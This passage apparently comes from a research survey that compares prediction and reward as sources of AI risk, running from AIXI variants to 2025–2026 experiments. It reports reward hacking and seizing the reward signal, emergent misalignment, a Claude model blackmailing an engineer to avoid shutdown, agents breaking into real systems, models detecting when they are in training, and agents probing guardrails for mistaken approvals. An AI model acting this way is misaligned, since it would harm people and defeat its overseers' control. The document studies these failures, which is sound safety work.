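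Using the predictor to plan directly brings back an older problem. If people always choose the action whose predicted camera images show the most happy faces, they may get a world in which people only look happy. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to ask the predictor for things such as the results of a research project. They still conclude that conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models. They expect training to instil prediction more reliably than other objectives because it is simple. They assume that training has succeeded in this, and that the model makes each prediction as accurate as possible without trying to make later ones easier.

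They are less sure whether the analysis fits models trained further with human feedback. They think it does fit models that reason step by step before answering. But users can trust such reasoning only if they know what kind of reasoner the model is predicting.

### Self-AIXI

A group at Google DeepMind that included Hutter and Veness also tried to replace planning with prediction. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues observe that AIXI wastes effort by searching through its possible futures again in every cycle. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero save some of this work by training a network to predict the moves their own searches select. Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of when such self-prediction leads to the best behaviour.

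Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two sets of hypotheses. As in AIXI, one consists of possible environments, ν. The other consists of policies, π, which are hypotheses about how the agent itself behaves. The agent observes its own actions and updates the weights of the policies just as it updates those of the environments. If *h* is the history so far, it chooses

$$\text{action}_t=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

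Here ω and *w* are the current weights, and Q is the total discounted reward the agent would expect in environment ν if it took action *a* now and followed policy π afterwards. AIXI's equation has a maximum for every future cycle, whereas this one maximises only over the present action and uses a forecast of the agent's own behaviour for later actions. The chosen action is at least as good as what the agent expected itself to do. It then becomes part of the data, so the next forecast reflects the improvement.

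For example, suppose an agent plays a game in repeated rounds. Pressing red earns 3 points and ends the round. Pressing blue earns nothing but allows a second press, in which blue earns 10 points and red earns nothing. AIXI plans ahead and presses blue twice. If Self-AIXI initially assigns a 50% chance to pressing blue the second time, it values the first blue press at 5 points, more than the 3 points for red, so it presses blue. It then presses blue again because 10 points is more than 0. Its predictions of its own actions improve, and it keeps pressing blue in later rounds.

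If the initial estimate is 20%, the first blue press seems to be worth only 2, so the agent presses red. It would choose blue at the second press, but it never gets there, so its forecast stays wrong unless its other behaviour provides a clue. Self-AIXI would get stuck because of a false belief about itself, whereas the minimiser in the lever example got stuck because of one about the world.

Catt and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call "sensible off-policy". It limits how much larger the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible performance can be after an untried action than after the actions it takes. If the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per cycle, the expected shortfall after the worst action must be less than about 1.11 times the usual one. The proof also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that its own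 policy is among the policies it considers. Under these conditions, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the most any policy could expect given the same beliefs shrinks towards zero on average. The agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence then comes arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" conjectures that the off-policy condition holds except in exotic cases, and leaves for later work which interesting policy classes contain the agent's own policy. Self-AIXI is also uncomputable. In small experiments with context-tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search, an approximation of it beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

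If a predictor can do so much of the planner's work, a system can pursue its reward as effectively as AIXI without a long search. Self-AIXI would have the same reason as AIXI to take control of its reward signal, because its one remaining planning step still picks the action with the highest expected reward. Catt and colleagues argue that separate models of the environment and of the agent itself would make Self-AIXI easier to inspect. They add that this advantage and the guarantees disappear if designers replace the Bayesian self-predictor with a black box, which a language model would be.

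### Whether reward becomes the goal

AIXI and Self-AIXI pursue reward by definition. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that systems trained with reward are different. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. He did not expect reinforcement learning to produce one by default.

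Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot works out that the button produces reward. If it pressed the button itself, this would train it to press the button more, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. Turner expected the robot to leave the button alone, because its training had given it reasons to pick up rubbish but none to care about the button.

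Turner answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. He also pointed out that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people do not make that their aim.

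Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to explore every option thoroughly. An agent in the real world that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. Turner accepted that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward never varied, but he did not consider this relevant in practice because, as far as he knew, no real system trained with reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as it becomes more capable. AIXI Labs believes that agents that keep learning over long horizons do approach it, though neither side has a proof.

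In 2023 he added that the essay concerned model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning how the environment works. A commenter on *when is reward ever the optimization target* argued that the claim fails even for these methods, because they can produce a system that does its own modelling and planning. In the commenter's example, a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to press the left lever and keeps pressing it after the reward moves to the right one. A network with memory that also receives its past rewards can learn to switch levers after a few failures, with no further training.

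This shows that a trained network can use reward as information about what to do next. But the game has no task apart from getting reward, so the result doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Testing that would require some cases where the network can get reward without doing the task, and others where it can do the task without getting reward.

Another commenter expected reward to become the goal of more capable agents. The commenter argued that people already choose actions by estimating future reward, but do it badly. An agent with a better model of the world and more accurate estimates would notice every way of getting reward, including taking control of the signal. The commenter acknowledged having only a theoretical argument and no direct evidence, and didn't claim that every possible agent would behave this way.

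Language models weaken one part of Turner's case. He had assumed that a system would develop goals related to its task long before it had any concept of reward. A model trained to predict human writing already has that concept before reinforcement learning begins, and its training text includes claims that advanced AI systems seek reward. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner later conceded that he had not understood this in 2022 and that direct pursuit of reward was more likely than he had thought. He still predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce reward-seeking unless developers deliberately trained for it.

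## 2025–2026: Experiments on whether harmful behaviour comes from prediction or from reward

Developers now train language models to predict first and use reward afterwards, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. In pretraining, a network spends weeks or months learning to predict an enormous collection of text and other data to produce a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the same network learns to imitate example answers, still by predicting the next token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and gets a reward for good ones. The reward may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers then connect the model to software that lets it use tools and pursue a task over many steps.

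These stages resemble AIXI's predictor and planner, but reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights (the strengths of the network's internal connections) that pretraining set. It doesn't add a separate planner that engineers could remove while keeping the predictor. AIXI also calculates expected reward whenever it acts, while a language model usually receives reward only during training. If the model compares plans, it does so inside the network or in the reasoning it writes before answering.

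The formula for reward training with a penalty for leaving the original predictor shows how the two stages combine. For a harmful action *h* and a safe action *s*, it gives

$$\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(s)}=\frac{P(h)}{P(s)}\;e^{\,(r(h)-r(s))/\beta}$$

The first factor on the right comes from prediction and the second from reward. Suppose a base model would take the harmful action 1% of the time, and a badly designed reward favours that action by 3 points, with β equal to 1. The trained model would then take it about 17% of the time. If the base model would have taken it only 0.01% of the time, the same reward would raise the figure to only 0.2%. If the reward is the same for both actions, the base model's tendency stays the same. Real training follows this formula only roughly, because what a network learns in one situation affects how it behaves in others.

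### Imitating insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuning used no reward. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, a result they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

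Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each kind of answer, then asked each resulting model 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

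Training on wrong answers in every field tested made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. In mixes of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

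To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning, then tested strengthening and weakening each one. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models.

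Their explanation is that pretraining teaches the model many characters, as janus's account of simulators would suggest, and that harmful fine-tuning makes the bad ones more likely. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that a villain is writing the assistant's answers and a 99% probability that a conscientious expert is. The villain leaves a security flaw 90% of the time and the expert 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of the villain by 18, so two of them raise the villain's probability to about 77%. If the user asked for flawed code to teach a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds would not change. Fine-tuning is not exactly Bayesian updating, but this would explain why the educational version had no effect.

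The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well, even though it was unrelated to code. This suggests that fine-tuning on insecure code had mostly changed which character the model played.

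These results count against the claim that danger comes only from reward, but fine-tuning on harmful answers differs from ordinary prediction of the world. A model pretrained on data that includes insecure code can learn who writes such code and in what circumstances. Betley and colleagues instead trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which the assistant itself answers with insecure code. The starting models were also not pure predictors. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, but even that version had been trained with a reward model to answer every request.

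### Rewarding wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for insecure code or for inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. In a control condition, they rewarded accurate answers. Many of the models rewarded for wrong answers became substantially misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In their reasoning, these models sometimes described themselves as a different character, such as a "bad boy", whereas the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

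A reward is a single number for a whole answer, so it gives the model much less information than a written example to copy does. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it. If so, reward caused the harmful behaviour by selecting something the model had learned through prediction. The experiment does not show how often ordinary rewards do this, because the team deliberately rewarded wrong answers.

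Training meant to improve a model's conduct can also have mixed results. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports tests on three models that went through character training, which included reinforcement learning based on a written constitution. None showed egregious misalignment on a version of Betley's test. But after the reinforcement learning, between 15% and 40.5% of their answers were subtly misaligned, compared with 1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In two examples, character-trained models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which gpt-oss-20b declined to do.

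### Changing what the predictor reads about AI

A more direct test of prediction is to change the pretraining text and examine the base model before it receives any reward. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. All four trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality data. One model had ordinary data. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. The other two had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

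The researchers then presented each model with 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and interviews, and the synthetic documents described similar situations. They based the other 1,503 on textbook material, for which they had written no synthetic documents.

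| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad AI cause harm is weaker. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% may be partly because the models could not tell the options apart. The extra documents about bad behaviour also made no difference on the textbook questions. The fall to 31% and 22% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary text about AI makes the models' choices worse.

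All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about good behaviour. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

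Developers may be able to get most of this benefit without repeating all of pretraining. When the good examples were added only in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic, the fine-tuned model had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. Models trained on the good examples had average scores two to four percentage points lower on seven tests of ability. The extra documents also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

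Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a predictor alone, because the base models had learned only to predict. It shows that text about AI can change what a model predicts an AI assistant will do. That prediction is harmless by itself, but it becomes the assistant's behaviour when someone uses the model as an assistant. Writers who forecast that AI will misbehave could therefore make their forecast more likely to come true. The study cannot show whether this effect would survive the training of a frontier model, because Tice and colleagues used small models, multiple-choice questions and no reinforcement learning.

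### Why Claude blackmailed engineers

Anthropic investigated whether prediction or reward caused harmful behaviour in its own Claude models. In a fictional test, a model working as an email assistant learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives two possible explanations. The rewards used after pretraining may have accidentally encouraged such behaviour, or the behaviour may have come from the pretrained model and later training failed to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible.

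The longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), argues that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools, so it hadn't covered situations like this one. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the safety training had tied good behaviour to the character of Claude.

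Kutasov and colleagues then changed the model's expectations about AI. They trained a base model to predict fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. They also trained a comparison model without the stories. Training on the stories substantially reduced misconduct in the tests, even though the stories did not mention blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave).

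The comparison model in the story experiment matters most for the harmless-predictor view. It had been through pretraining and imitation but no reinforcement learning, and it still misbehaved. However, the conversations it imitated may have come partly from models trained with reward, so reward could have influenced it indirectly.

Anthropic's case against reward as the cause is less complete. Its researchers ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model and found that behaviour improved during training, with the versions that started out better staying ahead. But these runs used only environments meant to make the model less harmful, so they can't rule out that other rewards, such as those for finishing coding tasks, had contributed to the blackmail. The success of the stories also doesn't prove that the behaviour came from pretraining, since a remedy can work without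 reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat if its environments rewarded cheating.

### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking, of which wireheading is the extreme case, means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure, for example by tampering with the tests a program must pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a model that learns a trick that works on one task might develop a general habit of doing whatever it can get an evaluator to reward. The model might then begin to reason about the evaluator and how to influence it.

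Experiments give some support to this progression. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems and found more deception and sabotage of oversight. Those models still scored 0% on the test that had detected misalignment in the models trained on bad advice, so learning to cheat did not make them malicious in general. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of the misalignment that follows when models learn to cheat on coding tasks in reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues cite it as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic training.

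A later Anthropic experiment compares production models with one deliberately trained to cheat. The experiment appears in Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. It uses a simulated cybersecurity exercise that a model can complete only by cheating, by attacking a simulated version of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8, trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking, carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an error range of about 26% to 52%. Eight other models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did.

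This is good evidence that a change in reward can turn a model that won't carry out an attack into one that will. It doesn't show that the predictor contributed nothing, because Anthropic didn't repeat the cheating training on a model with different pretraining. The researchers also made the exploits easy to measure willingness rather than skill, and the attack was simulated.

The origin of the real incidents is less clear. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while claiming in its reasoning to be in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic searched the model's training data for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Adding environments that rewarded good behaviour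 reduced it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The simulation was modelled on a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder reported OpenAI's early account that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later studied the agents' actions and written reasoning. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

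If reinforcement learning had taught the agents to pursue whatever determines their score, one would expect them to be interested in the scorer. But the agents had also learned from human writing, which includes accounts of people and machines that cheat on tests. The motive could have come from pretraining, from reinforcement learning, or from reinforcement learning strengthening something learned in pretraining. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it could not trace the motive to its source. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate how such motives arise from training and from the conditions in which agents work.

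A model's motive is uncertain because its written reasoning may not reveal why it acts. Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After further tests, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

One incident also provides no comparison. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to give the same rewards to models with different pretraining, give different rewards to copies of one pretrained model, and test all of them in the same situation. Even then, they might not be able to attribute a fixed share of the harmful behaviour to each influence. The influences multiply in the earlier formula, so the same faulty reward adds 16 percentage points of harmful behaviour to one base model and 0.2 to another.

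## 2025–2026: New designs built on a predictor without goals

Prediction and reward both shape a language model's weights, so it is hard to tell which of them causes the model's harmful behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a predictor whose training never rewards it for its effects on the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

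Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by combining the theories' predictions. Suppose a patient has a fever, and the system gives a probability of 70% to an infection and 30% to a drug reaction. If an antibiotic works 90% of the time against the infection and 5% of the time otherwise, the machine gives the antibiotic a 64.5% chance of working. Solomonoff's predictor does the same with programs instead of theories. Yudkowsky had objected that nobody could read the programs in AIXI's mixture, whereas Scientist AI should be able to explain its answers in words.

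Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more capable AI safely. They argue that understanding is "intrinsically safer than acting", which restates the harmless-predictor view, but they don't extend this to every predictor. A language model learns to continue text by people who want to survive and sometimes deceive one another, so it may imitate both tendencies even before any training with rewards. Scientist AI is meant to explain such behaviour without imitating it.

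The design includes several safeguards against hidden goals. The training objective doesn't depend on interaction with the world, so the system can't improve its score by changing events. The correct probabilities are the objective's single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to them. Users can also ask what would happen in a world where Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This safeguard is similar to the counterfactual oracle and has the same drawback, that the forecast may be wrong once people act on it.

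### LawZero's safety case

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that develops Scientist AI. Its main result so far is a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper's predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the predictor might assign 5%. A language model instead predicts which words come next, so it can assign a high probability to a popular falsehood.

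Before training, software would sort the data in a step called contextualisation. It would record direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and everything else only as claims that someone made. If the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data would record only that the society said so. The predictor would then have to explain why the society said it, and one possible explanation is that it is true. Likewise, the predictor would treat a character's plea not to be shut down as evidence about the writer, not as an example to copy.

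The second requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must not select a predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on those outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the model by how accurate they were in use. In the bank example, that kind of selection favoured the forecast that caused a run.

The 2026 design also handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently. The predictor estimates what would happen if separate software published a particular number. When several numbers would each prove accurate if published, that software chooses between them by criteria that people have written down and checked, such as which one leads to less harm. It could therefore publish 5% for the bank rather than 99%. This is planning, because the software chooses a forecast by its consequences, but it happens in code that people can inspect.

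The same software acts as a guardrail. Let *p*₁ be the predicted probability of some specified harm if it releases an answer, and *p*₀ the probability if it doesn't. It calculates

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a chosen threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of success, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, Δ is about 3.7. With a threshold of 1, the user gets no answer.

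Bengio and colleagues then bound the probability that training produces a predictor that would be dangerous even behind the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C\cdot R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

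They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to approve 100 harmful messages to each. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They present this figure only as an illustration, and independence is a poor assumption for a single network. One misunderstanding, such as about how flattery affects vulnerable people, could cause all the errors together, and if 1% of the networks had it, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 1%.

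A learned optimiser could also coordinate the errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the optimiser would still have to produce a very particular pattern of mistakes, which few predictors with the same score would share. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, they add, but could not alone prove that it is small. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

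LawZero has specified what contextualisation must achieve but has not published a finished algorithm for it. According to LawZero (2026), NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and testing parts of the system. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that LawZero has raised about $35 million and that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive.

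### Turning the predictor back into an agent

Anyone with access to Scientist AI could turn it into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025. The user asks what to do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, feeds the result back to the system and asks again. In symbols, the loop repeatedly chooses

$$\text{action}_t=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\;Q(\text{goal}\mid\text{history},\,a)$$

where Q is the predictor's probability. This is Karnofsky's longer program with the missing step, execution, put back. The guardrail could refuse harmful requests, but it is separate code, so somebody who stole the predictor could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security measures and regulation.

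Using the predictor as a guardrail on another agent creates a different problem, because the agent may search for actions that the guardrail will approve. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful actions then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. LawZero's formal argument doesn't cover such adversarial queries.

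A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubted that the system would lack goals. The commenter argued that a powerful generator of hypotheses would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that mismatches between its world model and reality could have the same effect as persistent goals. Part of this objection applies to the 2026 design, whose predictor does forecast the effects of its own answers. The design's safety depends on training that never favours one effect over another, so the predictor doesn't need to be ignorant of itself.

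Commercial pressure is harder to address through design. Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems, as Gwern had argued. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if people can get many of AI's benefits safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as an architectural bet that developers can direct growing capability into explanation instead of open-ended agency. LawZero is hedging that bet with research on agents built on the predictor, which it describes in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

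### Would an imitator of people be safe?

Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the 2025 Scientist AI paper, has also defended the kind of imitation that the paper treats as a source of danger. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which he and Hutter published in *AI Magazine* in 2025, considers a system that learns only to predict what a person would do and then does it. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. They argue that a system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and that advanced imitators should imitate people well.

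The simple argument is weakest when many imitators work together. The Scientist AI paper warns that even an AI that only imitates human goals could surpass people, because it can run many copies of itself that communicate quickly. No person has ever been in the position of a million tireless copies of one ambitious official. Even if each copy were a perfect imitation, the history of individual people would be little help in predicting what the copies could do together.

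Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators would be dangerous. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that a process making these choices to improve accuracy might try to take over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that accuracy is a short-term goal, and that the process has only ever affected a calculation inside a computer, so the simplest model of its effects stops when the calculation ends. But in their 2022 paper with Michael Osborne, they expected an advanced agent to test rival hypotheses about its reward when testing had little downside. A process that had learned about hardware faults from its data might likewise test whether it could exploit one, although its short horizon would limit what it could gain.

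Another of the six is Christiano's malign prior. Cohen and Hutter repeat an objection that Cohen put to Christiano in 2021, that a program could pick out important worlds more simply without simulating any beings. They add that the beings also have to specify where in the chosen world the data comes from, so they gain no advantage there. The dispute still depends on description lengths that neither side could measure.

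David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn to optimise. Cohen and Hutter point out that the rule has to fit all the data, and that even the most thorough people don't take over the world to be sure of finishing a task, so an accurate imitator would distinguish the two rules. The data may still not determine what an imitator would do in new situations, as with the route-finders whose two objectives gave the same answers throughout training. For example, no records show how a person would pursue a goal with powers that nobody has had.

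Another of the arguments comes from a short story that Gwern published in 2022, in which a model comes to believe that its text is the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story by taking over. Cohen and Hutter answer that this would require a text that sets up such a story, and that a human author couldn't write a plan that worked. This limit is firmer for pure imitation than for prediction because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, a predictor can produce work beyond anyone in its data if it predicts that such people will exist. A model continuing a story can also do harm without a plan to conquer the world, as when Claude blackmailed an engineer in a situation that Anthropic's researchers think it treated as a drama.

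Yudkowsky added in 2023 that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, which it might use to gain control. Cohen and Hutter reply that the simulated planner would reason as people do, and that the system wouldn't carry out a plan just by working it out. If the planner decides to send emails, none are sent unless something connects the plan to an email account. Developers now routinely make such connections, but the resulting actions would still be human-like, so this danger depends mostly on running many copies or on later training with reward.

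The last of the six is that a learned optimiser might imitate people only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter object that Hubinger and his co-authors had discussed reinforcement learning, and that their examples don't carry over to imitation. They also argue that nothing would teach such an optimiser that it continues to exist after the next update. And if all it does during training is approve the imitation, a fixed "yes" would work equally well, so further training should gradually remove the optimiser. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because the optimiser and the imitation might share parameters.

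Their point about what the optimiser could learn is open to challenge, since language models read descriptions of how developers train them. An experiment by LawZero suggests that a model could also get information about its training from its own internal activity. Researchers masked or added noise to this activity during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers mask activity like this during training, so a network might be able to detect that it is in training. The experiment doesn't show that any network would have a reason to use this information.

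Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and leave imitators mostly alone. Few widely used language models would count as imitators in their sense, because developers also train them with reward. Their simple argument also depends on whom the system imitates. Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning on harmful answers can make a model behave more like a villain. The argument may still apply to such a model, since no human villain has conquered the world.

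### Pretrained networks as AIXI's predictor

In the 2026 post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Cole Wyeth argues that AIXI's division has turned out to be a fairly accurate picture of modern AI. Researchers can read a pretrained network's probability for every next token but can't explain most of what happens inside it, so it is close to the black-box predictor in Hutter's equation. Developers then train it with reward. Wyeth thinks the embedded-agency objections may matter less at present, because AI is improving itself mainly by speeding up software engineering rather than by rewriting its own code.

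He values AIXI because it leads researchers to look for kinds of control that engineers might achieve, such as reading a network's forecasts, keeping its planning horizon short or making it cautious when its models disagree. These researchers don't assume that they can find an object labelled "human values" inside the network.

Wyeth concedes that the resemblance weakens after reinforcement learning. This training produces a policy, a rule that outputs actions, without exposing any explicit planning. Researchers may no longer be able to read the network's original forecasts.

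In the comments, Wyeth considers how a system trained on reward might come to pursue something else. Reward might stop arriving after deployment, the system might change its view of reward when it thinks about its own nature, or it might have learned a substitute goal all along. He has become less worried about the last two possibilities because developers reward systems across a very wide range of tasks. He asks why a change of date would break a system's goal but not its abilities. The agents that ran past the moved coin suggest that a goal can fail while abilities remain, since they still played the level competently.

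### An agent that assumes the worst

Wyeth helped start AIXI Labs, which was announced in July 2026. The lab aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence could cause extinction, and to apply safety measures from cautious variants of AIXI to agents built on language models. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The lab doesn't plan to use reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and one member said the lab would rather advise against doing so.

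The lab focuses on what it calls traps, mistakes from which an agent can't recover. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that there are none, so an agent can safely learn by trying everything. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent for worlds with traps in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a number β. It then chooses

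$$\pi^{*}=\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\;\min_{\nu\,\in\,\mathcal{M}_\beta}V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here M_β is the set of models the agent kept, and V is the reward it would expect from following policy π if model ν were true. The agent plans for the worst model in this set, whereas AIXI averages over its models.

In the earlier lever example, pressing gives a reward of 1 under program A (weight 0.8) and 0 under program B (weight 0.2), and waiting gives 0.5 under both. With β at 0.7, the agent keeps only program A and presses. With β at 0.9, it keeps both programs. The worst reward from pressing is then 0 and the worst from waiting is 0.5, so it waits.

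On its own, the cautious version would never find out what the lever does, so Cohen and Hutter let it sometimes hand control to a human mentor, as BoMAI does. If the mentor presses the lever and gets a reward of 1, that rules out program B, and the agent can press the lever itself in future. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

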